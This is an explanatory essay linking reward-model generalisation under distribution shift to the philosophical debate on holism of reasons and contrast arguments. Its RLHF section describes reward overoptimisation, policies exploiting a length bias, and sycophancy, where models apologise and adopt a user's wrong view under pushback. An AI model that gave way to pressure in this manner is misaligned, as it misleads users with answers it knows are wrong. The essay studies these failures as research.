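# Do learned reward features hold in new contexts? Invariance and reward model generalisation under distribution shift

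## What a reward model learns, and how its use departs from its training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response or an action to estimate how much people would prefer it. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same request. They then train a second model, such as a chatbot or a robot's controller, to produce responses or actions that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several stages in training large language models.

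A reward model is trained on comparisons from a limited set of cases, but its scores are used in other cases too. It may have learned that people like thorough answers, dislike refusals, or appreciate an apology. A low error on the training cases does not show that those properties matter in the same way in unfamiliar ones.

### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses, then marks a preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have five points, with a tie in the middle. An early Anthropic project used eight points, which rules out ties. Before training, developers usually reduce the mark to a single bit that records which response the labeller preferred. The preferred response may still be wrong, since the label only compares it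 with the other one.

To turn these bits into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a score r and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of −1 gives 0.27. Since only gaps matter, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that the zero point of the score is arbitrary for each prompt, so a response that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. Zhao also treats the formula as a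 local approximation. Real labels reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values, and the formula does not represent any of these separately.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to make the following loss, averaged over all comparisons, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose an assistant has made a mistake in a sum and the user points it out. Judges compare two responses that both correct the sum, one of which apologises first. If 73 out of 100 judges prefer the one with the apology, each of their votes pushes its score lead up during fitting by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the size of that lead, and each of the 27 opposing votes pushes it down by an amount proportional to σ(gap). The pushes balance when 73 × (1 − σ) = 27 × σ, which gives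 σ = 0.73 and a gap of almost exactly 1. The model has therefore learned to add about 1 to the score for an apology.

### From scores to behaviour

Lambert outlines the pipeline that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a 2022 system that many later recipes drew on. Developers first used roughly 10,000 examples to teach a language model to follow instructions. They then trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they had the language model write responses to another 31,000 prompts, scored the responses with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to raise its scores. The model being adjusted is called the policy. Recipes in 2026 have many more stages. For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the learned score with an automatic check of the answer, but they still depend on a learned score for qualities that no program can check.

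Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of the starting model. For a fixed prompt x this trade-off has an exact solution, which Zhao derives:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives response y, and π(y | x) is the probability after optimisation. If a response scores one point more than its rival, optimisation multiplies its odds against that rival by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5 that factor is about 7.4, so an assistant that apologised half the time before optimisation would apologise 88% of the time if apologising scored one point more than not apologising, and 12% of the time if it scored one point less. Optimisation thus turns a modest preference among judges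 into a strong habit in the policy, and if a score has the wrong sign, the policy will strongly favour the wrong behaviour.

### Features, contexts and invariance

A *feature* is a repeatable property of a response, action or state that can affect its score, such as an apology. The *context* is everything else about the case, including the prompt, what came before, and the other features of the response. A feature's effect in a context is the score of the response with the feature minus the score of the same response without it. The sign of this effect is the feature's *valence* (for, against or neither), and its size is the feature's *weight*. A feature is *invariant* over a stated range of contexts if its valence is the same in all of them, and invariant in a stronger sense if its weight is also the same.

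These definitions apply both to the preferences that developers mean to capture (the standard) and to the scores that the reward model has learned, and the two can differ. In a variant of the apology example, the assistant's sum was right, but the user insists that it was wrong. Both candidate responses say that the sum was right, but one opens by apologising for the supposed mistake. If people now dislike the apology as much as they liked it before, its effect under the standard is −1, and the probability that a judge prefers the response with the apology is 0.27. A reward model whose training data included apologies only after real errors had no examples from which to learn this, so it still gives the apology +1 and predicts a probability of 0.73.

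The learned feature is perfectly invariant, and that is the problem. The model's average loss is 0.58 when the error is real but 1.04 under mistaken pressure, well above the 0.69 that a coin toss would incur. Measurements taken only in the first context would not reveal the difference. More generally, what is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite reason, in another, a possibility philosophers call holism of reasons.

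Assistants do behave as the example would predict. According to *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a language model will often apologise and adopt the user's view when the user firmly tells it that it is wrong, even if its answer was correct. Evaluators have therefore had to separate cases where the original answer was correct from cases where it was wrong, although the model's outward behaviour, giving way, is the same in both. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) classes a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one under pushback as "regressive" sycophancy and the opposite change as "progressive".

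Researchers can also estimate the effects of features from preference data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) extracted recurring differences between paired responses and estimated how each changes the predicted win rate, holding length constant. In user votes on the public site Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. These figures are averages over all the contexts in a dataset, so a feature that helps a little everywhere can have the same average effect as one that helps greatly in most contexts and does harm in the rest. They are also correlations, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge.

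### Four ways in which use departs from training

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the result of drawing a prompt, then a pair of responses to it, then a label for the pair. Any of these three draws can change. A feature's value under the standard can also change, but that is a different kind of change.

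**New prompts.** Suppose all the training comparisons that included apologies were about arithmetic mistakes, and the assistant now handles travel bookings. People may want an apology for a botched booking just as much, but the training did not determine how the reward model would score one. The same problem arises in robotics when a robot encounters a new scene. In an example from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn "avoid laptops" when the person meant "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects". Both rules fit the demonstrations, but they give different results when the robot carries coffee past some other electrical device. *GIFT* distinguishes this from a second failure, in which the person's preferences are again unchanged and the robot has learned them correctly for familiar objects, but its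 scores for unfamiliar objects are arbitrary.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves that the gap between the average learned reward and the average true reward in use is at most C times the root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution. The coefficient C grows as the cases in use become rarer in the training data, and it is no larger than the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses. If prompts in which a user wrongly presses the assistant make up 5% of the training prompts and 50% of those in use, with the mix otherwise unchanged, the prompt factor is √(0.05 × 10² + 0.95 × 0.526²), or about 2.3. For a given response factor, this more than doubles the guaranteed limit on the gap. If the training data contain no such prompts, as in the apology example, the prompt factor is infinite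 and there is no guarantee. The limit describes the worst case, and the actual error may be far smaller. Developers also cannot calculate the training error from pairwise labels, because it depends on true rewards that nobody observes.

**New responses.** Even when the prompts stay the same, the policy's responses drift during training away from those that people compared. In the arithmetic example both responses corrected the sum, so the reward model was never trained on an apology that left the sum wrong. A policy trained to earn the extra point may start to produce one. Zhao gives a similar case in which annotators prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then writes needlessly long answers. In both cases the policy produces responses that the comparisons did not cover, while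 people's standards stay the same. With hard enough optimisation, the score can keep rising after true preference has stopped rising, which is called overoptimisation.

**New judges or labelling rules.** A label depends on who gives it and on the instructions they follow. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, its researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases, and they said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) treats this as a clear case of annotators extending the designers' judgement. On that view, the standard is the designers', so a new team of annotators or a reworded rule can change the labels without changing the standard. During the making of *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, better instructions raised the rate at which annotators did not disagree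 about a comparison from 0.63 to 0.75.

Judges also differ in what they can check. A judge who does not know whether the sum was right may well favour the apology under pressure because it reads as gracious. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic published, in which agreement with the user's views was among the features that best predicted preference. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. If the standard is what people would prefer once they knew the facts, a reward model that reproduces those choices fails to meet it, even though it fits its labels.

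**The value of a feature can itself change with context.** An apology deserves a different verdict when the assistant was right and the user is wrong, even if the judges make no errors and the labelling rule stays the same. Movva and colleagues found what looks like a natural example in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. Responses that stressed environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than others, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as being of the centre or left. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The same annotators might well favour responses that mention it on prompts where it matters, and a reward model that carried the penalty over would then mispredict their preferences.

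Zhao sets out a related distinction from statistics between covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule from input to label stays stable, and concept shift, where the rule itself changes. The apology case can be classified as either, depending on how much of it the input includes. If the input includes only the apology, the case is concept shift, because the probability of preference falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If the input also includes who was right about the sum, it is covariate shift, because one stable rule covers both contexts and only the frequency of the inputs has changed. A feature that people favour in one context can therefore count against a response in another, even though their standard has not changed.

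### Why the remedies differ

A drop in accuracy alone is not enough to identify its cause. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lower it in HH-RLHF, but those datasets differ in their prompts, responses and judges. Tests that move a reward model from one dataset to another have the same limitation. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker model and tested them on other datasets of the same broad kind. In one pairing, the trained model was 0.33 points more accurate than its weak teacher on the dataset it was trained on, but 2.61 points less accurate on another. Differences in prompts, response styles and annotation protocols may all have contributed.

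The cause matters because a fix for one shift can fail to address another. For new prompts, developers can identify which kinds are missing before any labelling starts, then collect comparisons on them. That does little about new responses, which require either repeated comparisons between the current policy's outputs as the policy changes, or a heavier KL penalty to keep the policy near the responses that people have judged. Tang and colleagues split their coefficient into two factors for this reason.

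When the problem lies with the judges, more comparisons from the same judges will lower the loss without bringing the reward model closer to the intended standard. Developers have to decide whose preferences count, then write rules that express them and find judges who can check the facts.

If the value of an apology really changes in a new context, training requires comparisons from that context and a reward model that can let the apology's effect depend on whether there was an error, which statisticians call an interaction. Without the interaction, the new comparisons can fail to correct the model. If a model must assign the apology one fixed contribution and is trained on equal numbers of comparisons from both contexts, the best fit is zero, so it predicts 0.5 in each context and is wrong in both. Large neural networks are not restricted in this way, but they still need to tell the contexts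 apart, which here means working out who was right about the sum. A developer who mistakes the reversal for noise may make things worse by training the model to score apologies the same way in every context, which would be sensible for a feature people never cared about but here would make the model's mistake permanent.

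## Why a factor's role in one case does not settle its role in the next

The apology that improves one response and spoils another raises the question of whether a feature that is a reason for an action in one case must be a reason for it in every case. Moral philosophers, who usually call such a feature a "factor" or a "consideration", have argued over this since the early 1980s. Atomists say it must, and holists say it need not. This dispute is part of a larger one between generalists, who think sound moral judgement depends on principles, and particularists, who think it does not.

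Jonathan Dancy's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, distinguishes absolute principles from contributory ones. An absolute principle about promises would make every broken promise wrong, whatever else was true of it. Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise counts against an action, but other features can outweigh it. Atomists and holists disagree about contributory principles. The features of a reward model also contribute in this sense, since an apology can raise a score that other features lower.

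### Ross's intuitive induction

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic theory of contributory principles in 1930. He listed seven kinds of "prima facie duty", among them keeping promises, acting justly and not causing harm, and held that each always counts, though not always equally. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, reads him as letting a duty's weight change with the circumstances while its valence (whether it counts for or against an act) stays fixed.

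According to Dancy, Ross thought we learn that a factor's valence stays fixed by "intuitive induction". Once we recognise that a promise counts in favour of an action in one case, we can tell immediately that it must count in favour everywhere. Similarly, a child who has grasped with pebbles that two and two make four does not need to check the result with apples. Ross did not think we learn moral principles by ordinary induction, which would mean examining many broken promises, finding that each action was worse for breaking one, and concluding that the next probably will be too.

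Dancy replies with counterexamples, doubts that anyone has a reason to expect a feature to work the same way in every case, and asks what in a single case could reveal how it works in all the others. Generalists have answered all three replies.

### Features that seem to change sides

Suppose I promise not to keep my next three promises, and then promise to meet you for lunch. My promise to come now seems to be a reason to stay away. Or suppose a law forbids something in private life that the law should not regulate. Illegality is often a reason not to do something, but here it may be a reason to do it, as a protest.

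Dancy's favourite example concerns belief. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know that a drug is making red things look blue to me and blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Suppose an object is equally likely to be red or blue, and that without the drug 95% of red objects and 5% of blue objects look red to me. A red appearance then raises the probability that the object is red from 50% to 95%, whereas with the drug it lowers that probability to 5%.

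Generalists often reply that in such cases the feature keeps its valence but something stronger outweighs it. An atomist could hold that the appearance still supports "red" after the drug, and that the appearance together with my knowledge of the drug is a separate, stronger reason for "blue". In log-odds, the holist would record the appearance's effect as −2.9, and the atomist would record it as +2.9 and −5.9, which gives the same total apart from rounding. Väyrynen points out in *Reasons and Moral Principles* that examples alone cannot decide between the two accounts, because people who disagree about the theory will also disagree about which account fits the example. The choice matters less for someone who only has to predict the verdict, because on either account adding the red appearance now moves the verdict towards "blue".

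Schroeder (2008), in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, gives a different reply for cases where a reason seems to vanish. You see Tom Grabit leave the library, pull a book from under his shirt and hurry off, so you have good reason to believe that he stole a book. If Tom has an identical twin, Tim, many philosophers judge that what you saw is no longer any reason to think Tom did it. Schroeder then adds a third identical sibling, Tam. Blaming Tom would be a worse mistake with three siblings than with two, so your evidence must still have had some weight in the twin case. Schroeder's explanation is that people seldom mention very weak reasons, and so mistake a weak reason for none.

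Arithmetic supports Schroeder. If Tom and his siblings are equally likely culprits, the sighting leaves the probability that Tom is the thief at one half with one sibling and one third with two, both far higher than the chance that any given visitor to the library is a thief. But a reason that only gets weaker never starts to favour the opposite conclusion. Schroeder's argument therefore answers some of the holist's examples of vanishing reasons, but not the examples of reversal, such as the drug and the protest.

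### Reasons and the conditions they depend on

Jonathan Bennett, Joseph Raz and Brad Hooker have each defended versions of a more ambitious reply, that the examples describe the reasons incompletely. On this view, my full reason for fixing your bicycle is that I promised freely, knowing the relevant facts, to do something permissible. They argue that this full reason never switches from counting for an act to counting against it, and that the promise alone seemed to switch only because it was one part of the reason.

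Holists answer that not everything on which a reason depends is part of the reason. They use a set of terms for the other parts:

- An *enabler* is a fact that must be present for another fact to be a reason.
- A *disabler* is a fact that stops another fact from being the reason it would otherwise have been.
- An *intensifier* increases the weight of a reason.
- An *attenuator* decreases it.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), McKeever and Ridge illustrate most of these with a joke. That a remark would be funny is a reason to make it if the audience will appreciate it (an enabler), but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive (a disabler). It is a stronger reason if the mood is too sombre (an intensifier) and a weaker one if everyone has heard the joke before (an attenuator). *Applications in the Theory of Practical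 Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout by Berker, adds "flippers", which turn a reason for an action into a reason against it. The user's mistake about the sum is a flipper for the apology.

Dancy uses these terms to explain his objection to whole reasons. My promise to fix your bicycle counts in favour of fixing it. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is not another point in favour, and only allows the promise to count. If we keep adding such conditions, the full list guarantees that there is a reason somewhere in it, but Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee. He also sees no obvious end to the list. Berker disputes that last point in a handout, because it is hard to think of more than three or four conditions for any of Dancy's examples. Another worry, which McKeever and Ridge credit to Price, is that a reason made of many facts may seldom occur twice, so atomism would be true of reasons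 too specific to appear in many new cases.

Raz's argument for whole reasons does not rest on examples. He says nothing about value is arbitrary, so if enjoyment is a reason in one case and not in another, some difference between the cases must explain why. If that difference is not part of the reason, he finds it unacceptable that the reasons for and against the action omit something relevant to evaluating it. Cullity's half of *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002) offers an answer. In his example, birds damage a vineyard in a year when the nearby trees did not flower before the harvest. The trees' failure to flower helps explain the damage if they normally flower by then, but not if they never do, even if flowering would have prevented the damage. So something can make a difference without being part of the explanation. Likewise, when I go to the pub because I would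 enjoy it, the absence of malice in my enjoyment is a background condition and not part of my reason. Malice can still be a reason against a malicious act, so the holist has not left it out of account.

Roger Crisp looks for invariance in more basic reasons, as do David McNaughton and Piers Rawling. Lying may count against one action and not against another. Crisp holds that when it does count, the real reason is that the lie is dishonest, and dishonesty always counts against an action. Similarly, the fact that my son expects me in London today is a reason to go only because I promised him. Dancy doubts that even the virtues always count in favour of an action. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that hardly seems a reason to do it. Rebecca Stangl takes a position in between, on which a virtue can count for one action and against another, but a vice always counts against an action.

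### Is there any reason to expect sameness?

Even if every counterexample failed, Dancy would still ask why a feature that counts in favour once should always do so, and he thinks nobody has given a real answer. He agrees with generalists that a change of valence needs an explanation, but says that some other difference between the cases will provide one. In his view, reasons for belief, ordinary practical reasons and aesthetic reasons all vary with context. For example, a metaphor that is effective in one poem can be trite in another. He argues that it would be strange if only moral reasons worked differently, especially as nobody can say exactly which reasons are moral. In a handout, Berker questions the claim about reasons for belief. Many epistemologists would deny that the way things seem is a basic reason for belief at all, and it is less clear that whatever gives us reason to believe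 that 1 + 2 = 3 could ever count against a belief.

Several generalists accept that reasons vary from case to case but deny that this threatens principles. According to Väyrynen, and to McKeever and Ridge, a principle can include the conditions that disable a reason. For example, having promised to do something is a reason to do it unless the promise was given under duress or deception. This principle has no exceptions, even though the promise is a reason in some cases and not in others. McKeever and Ridge find the same structure in Kant, for whom the fact that an act would make someone happy arguably counts in its favour if the act is consistent with the moral law, and counts for nothing otherwise.

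Dancy and Margaret Little, another particularist, respond that if reasons depend on context, it would be a "cosmic accident" if they fit a finite set of rules. McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply is being a pleasure that is not malicious, then it is no accident that pleasure counts unless it is malicious. They also argue that a wise person who judges reliably in a full range of unfamiliar situations must be responding to a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters that work in regular ways, since otherwise that reliability would be a mystery. Critics answer that this exaggerates how reliable wise people are, and that moral skill may well fail in utterly novel circumstances.

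If this argument from wisdom works, it gives a reason to expect a pattern, but not the reason to expect sameness that Dancy asked for. A pattern can include reversals, as the principle about happiness shows. Holton's half of the symposium further weakens the demand for a pattern. He suggests that each true moral verdict might follow from some finite set of true principles without any single finite set yielding them all. Each of his principles includes an unstated clause, "and that's it", which means that no other principle overrides it in the case at hand.

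### What could one case reveal?

Suppose that promises do count in favour everywhere. Dancy's remaining question is what I could notice about one promise that would let me know this.

The usual answer is an isolation test, on which a feature is relevant in a case if and only if it would decide the matter in any case where it was the only relevant feature. Berker shows that this test would give Ross what he needs. If a lie counts against an action in one case, then by the test, an action that involves a lie is wrong wherever lying is the only relevant feature. Because that conclusion does not depend on the details of the original case, it is equally true in every other case, so by the same test lying counts against an action in all of them.

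Dancy argues that every feature passes a test that considers it in isolation. If the colour of my shoelaces were the only relevant feature of my situation, it would decide what I should do, because we have supposed that it is relevant and that nothing else is. Imagining a case in which the feature is the only one present, rather than the only relevant one, does not help, because no action could be kind and have no other features. Some reasons may also never occur alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two prisoners must each decide whether to betray the other, Dancy holds that one prisoner has reasons only if the other does, so the test would miss these reasons. He compares the test to working out how much a footballer contributed to a win by asking what would have happened with no other players on the field.

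This objection rules out one way of generalising from a single case to all others. Dancy thinks it was probably the only way, but the objection does not prove that there is no other.

### Default reasons and a mixed view

If any feature can be a reason in a suitable context, killing may seem no more important in itself than the colour of one's shoelaces. Some particularists avoid this consequence by holding that certain features are *default* reasons, which need no enabler and count unless something prevents them. On Dancy's account, something must explain why pain is not bad in a particular case, but its being bad needs no further explanation. Mark Lance and Margaret Little go further and treat "pain is bad" as a defeasible generalisation, true in normal or privileged conditions. Another is "lying is wrong", which does not apply in a game where bluffing is part of the fun.

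Cullity combines both sides of the debate by holding that some features change valence and others never do. Enjoyment, promises and legality can each be directed at something good or bad. He calls them "presumptive" reasons, which count unless the badness of their object undermines them. But making someone suffer for your own enjoyment always counts against an action, even if the victim is a megalomaniac whom someone must harm to save the world. That description already includes what makes the enjoyment bad, so its valence cannot reverse. Dancy can accept some examples of this kind, because in his view invariant reasons would owe their invariance to their particular content and not to being reasons.

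### Is the holist's notion of a reason coherent?

Berker's main objection is that particularists cannot say what they mean by a reason. He takes them to hold that any feature's valence can change with context and that no finite formula describes how reasons combine into an overall verdict.

He compares reasons to forces. In Newton's physics, one body pulls on another with a force that depends only on their masses and positions, and the separate forces add up to a total. If each pull also depended on every other body present, and the pulls combined in a way nobody could write down, it would be unclear what "the force that this body exerts on that one" meant. It could not mean the motion that would result if this body acted alone, or the difference that removing it would make, because the other forces might change too. It also could not mean this body's share of the total, because there might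 be no such share.

Berker requires only that a reason for an action always raises the total in its favour and that a reason against it always lowers it. He does not require additivity, the assumption that a verdict is a plain sum of separate contributions, which Shelly Kagan had attacked in 1988. The formula r₁² + r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the signed weights of two reasons, fails Berker's requirement because if r₁ were −3, a reason against the action would add 9 to the total in its favour. Berker argues that particularists who say nobody can state the formula for combining reasons cannot know that it meets his requirement.

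Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that particularists do not need to know this. Their view only has to leave it possible, and a rule that cannot be stated can meet the requirement. For example, reasons might simply add up in some contexts, while reasons against an action count double in others, with no finite way to specify which contexts are which. Particularists could also point out that reasons have behaved as required in every case they have considered. This second reply is awkward for them, because a generalist could use the same kind of evidence to argue that promises always count.

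Lechler also explains how a reason against an action can seem to strengthen the case for it. Bar A has live music, which I like, and bar B has none. I learn that the musicians at A are bad, and now prefer B. Then I learn that they play folk music, which I do not much like either. But I mind bad playing less in folk music, so I end up less opposed to A than before. Suppose that the live music counts +2, the bad playing −5 and the folk style −1, and that the folk style also reduces the bad playing to −2. The total for A goes from +2 to −3 and then to −1. Lechler calls the −1 the *direct* contribution of the folk style, and its weakening of another reason the *indirect* one. The direct contribution is negative, as it should be for a reason against A, and on her account a clear notion of a reason requires only that.

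The objection applies only to holists who also deny that reasons combine by a finite rule. It does not arise for a reward model's scores, because they come from a finite formula, however large. An apology's effect on the score in a given context is always well defined, even if it varies widely between contexts.

### Three claims about variation

Holism in the strict sense is the claim that a feature could count in favour of one action and against another, because nothing in the nature of a reason requires it to always count the same way. This is compatible with some features never changing. A second claim is that features do vary, and that promises, illegality and enjoyment, for example, count in favour of some actions and against others. A third is that someone who has seen a feature count in favour of an action in one case may not simply assume that it will do so in the next.

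Atomists might explain away every example of a feature that varies, or even prove that a reason must be invariant, which would defeat the claim that features could vary. It is harder to defeat the claim that a feature's role in one case does not settle its role in the next, because that claim depends on how little we can learn from a case. Suppose that 90% of features are invariant, and that the other 10% count in favour in familiar cases and against in unfamiliar ones. If I see a feature count in favour in a familiar case, the chance that it is invariant is still 90%, because both kinds count in favour there. A hundred more familiar cases would not change that, but one clear unfamiliar case would show which kind it is. I might accept those odds for a single feature. But if a judgement depends on 20 such features, each independently 90% likely to be invariant, the chance that all 20 are invariant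 is only 12%.

Even if the generalists are right, I still have to work out whether a factor plays the same role in a new case. If a reason is the whole set of facts that make it count, I have to find out which facts of the first case belonged to it. If dishonesty, rather than lying, always counts, I have to judge whether this lie is dishonest. A finite rule helps only if I know every disabler on its list, and a default reason helps only if I can tell that conditions are normal, which is often uncertain in a new kind of case.

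Sometimes there is reason to expect a feature to play the same role in a new case. The reason may be the feature's content, as with making people suffer for fun, or evidence from cases that differ in the right ways. Väyrynen warns that generalising from individual cases is unsafe if holism is true, and that it may be especially risky to apply conclusions from the simplified examples of moral theory to more complicated real cases. He adds that careful study of a wide range of cases may still help to identify features whose role does not vary.

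### What other cases still teach

Critics object that if nothing carries over from one case to the next, nobody could learn from moral experience, yet people plainly do. A teenager who comes to see why tact mattered on one occasion is more tactful afterwards. Dancy does not deny this, but he says that people learn the range of differences a feature can make, much as a competent speaker knows the many things "and" can do in a sentence without reducing them to one core meaning. He accepts that a feature that mattered in one case might well matter in another, but not that it must, so one has to look at the new case to see whether it does.

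When other philosophers asked how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how, since they learn from examples without being given moral rules. Guarini trained such a network and reported the results in the journal *Topoi*. The network read short descriptions of cases, one phrase at a time. In each case, Jack or Jill killed the other or allowed the other to die, with one of six motives and one of eight consequences. The network had 24 hidden units, whose values after each phrase fed back into the next step as a memory. Guarini trained it on 59 cases to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one, and tested it on 267 others. Training went much faster when he also gave it the correct verdict on each partial description.

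Guarini then studied how the hidden units represented all 326 cases. The direction in which those representations varied most separated the permissible acts neatly from the impermissible ones, and similar cases grouped together although nobody had told the network which cases were alike. Guarini concludes that contributory standards describe the network better than thoroughgoing holism does. Under a contributory standard, a feature always counts the same way, for or against an act, though its weight may change. This is close to Ross's view as Berker reads it. Guarini adds in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) that the network cannot explicitly represent reasons or offer them to anyone.

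Guarini's network learned to classify cases without explicit moral rules, as Dancy suggested, but the features it learned seem to behave more regularly than Dancy would expect. That regularity may come from the cases. Guarini chose the training verdicts, and the test cases recombine the same few people, acts, motives and consequences. If the training verdicts never required the same motive to count for an act in one case and against it in another, the network had no examples from which to learn that this can happen, and a test built from the same materials would not reveal that it hadn't learned this.

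## What a comparison of two cases that differ in one factor can show

To find out what a factor contributes, we can imagine two cases that differ only in that factor and ask whether they deserve different verdicts. Philosophers call this a contrast argument, and it resembles a controlled experiment. If the verdicts differ, the factor matters in that pair. When the verdicts are the same, people usually conclude that the factor makes no difference in itself, in that pair or in any other case. Philosophers dispute whether one pair can support a conclusion about every case.

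### Smith, Jones and the drowned cousin

The best-known contrast argument concerns killing and letting die. In 1973 the American Medical Association endorsed the view that doctors may sometimes stop treatment and let a patient die, but may never kill one. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, attacked this view with two stories. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the child in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under.

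Rachels insists that the two cases be exactly alike in every other respect, since any other difference might explain the verdicts. He thinks Jones behaved no better than Smith. If letting die were less bad in itself, Jones could defend himself at least partly by saying that he only let the child die, but Rachels thinks this is no defence at all. He then applies the result to doctors, who act from humane motives and differ from Smith and Jones in most other ways too. He says the "bare difference" between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in their cases either. He thinks people believe otherwise because most killings they hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die involve humane doctors, so they mistake the badness of the murderer's motive for the badness of killing itself.

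Some critics question the Smith and Jones cases themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Scott Hill's objection that the cases differ in a second way, because Jones could choose between killing his cousin and letting him die, whereas Smith could not merely let his cousin die. Hill argues that a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and kills him anyway, is worse than either of them. Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. She thinks that if killing one of them would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

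Warren Quinn accepts that the two men may be equally bad but denies that this answers the question. He argues that killing is harder to *justify* than letting die, which can be true even if the two are equally bad when unjustified. The police, for example, can justify entering your home without permission more easily than a neighbour can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. So a difference in how blameworthy two acts are need not match the difference in how much it takes to justify them.

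### Kagan's objection to generalising

Even if Rachels is right about Smith and Jones, other pairs of cases give the opposite result. In an example from Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, you are driving two people to hospital for life-saving treatment. A boulder is rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside, and if you stop to free him, the other two will die. In a second version, the boulder is blocking the road, and you can get past only by pushing it onto Charlie. You may drive on in the first version, but you may not push the boulder in the second. By Rachels's reasoning, this pair would show that the difference between doing and allowing harm always matters, while Smith and Jones would show that it never does. If both pairs are sound, it must be a mistake to generalise from one pair to all cases.

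Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, used such conflicts to identify the missing premise, which is that if a factor matters at all, any two cases that differ only in that factor will differ in moral status. He traces this premise to what he calls the Additive Assumption, on which the status of an act is the "net balance or sum" of the separate effects of its factors. If each factor always adds the same amount, one clean comparison is enough to measure its effect. But Kagan asks why the effects should add, rather than multiply or combine in some other way. Kamm likewise defends a Principle of Contextual Interaction, on which a property can behave differently in different contexts.

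The Additive Assumption therefore needs a separate defence, which a single pair of cases cannot provide. One pair shows one difference in one setting, and that result is consistent with many different rules about what would happen in other settings. The question is still open, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* list defences of contrast arguments by Malm and Purves and further criticism by Asscher.

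### Two factors and four cases

Let a be 1 when the factor of interest is present and 0 when it is absent, let b do the same for one feature of the context, and let f(a, b) be the value of the resulting case. The contrast for a is f(1, b) − f(0, b). Whether it depends on b is a question about all four combinations, which a single number can summarise:

interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

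This is the contrast for a when b is present, minus the contrast for a when b is absent. Three simple rules give three different results:

| Rule | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | Contrast for a when b = 0 | Contrast for a when b = 1 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a·b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a(1 − 2b) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

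A pair of cases that differ in one factor measures that factor's effect in one context, and it takes all four cells to see whether b alters the effect. Someone who looked only at cases without b would find a contrast of 1 under both the first rule and the third, and would not learn that under the third rule the factor counts against the act when b is present. Under the second rule they would find no contrast and might conclude, as Rachels did about killing, that the factor is irrelevant. Looking only at cases with b would not separate the first rule from the second. Three cells are not enough either, because the interaction could still be any number, depending on the fourth.

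The apology example follows the third rule, since the effect of apologising is +1 after a real mistake and −1 after an imagined one, which gives an interaction of −2. The test works for a reward model even though its score has an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, because each contrast for *a* compares responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

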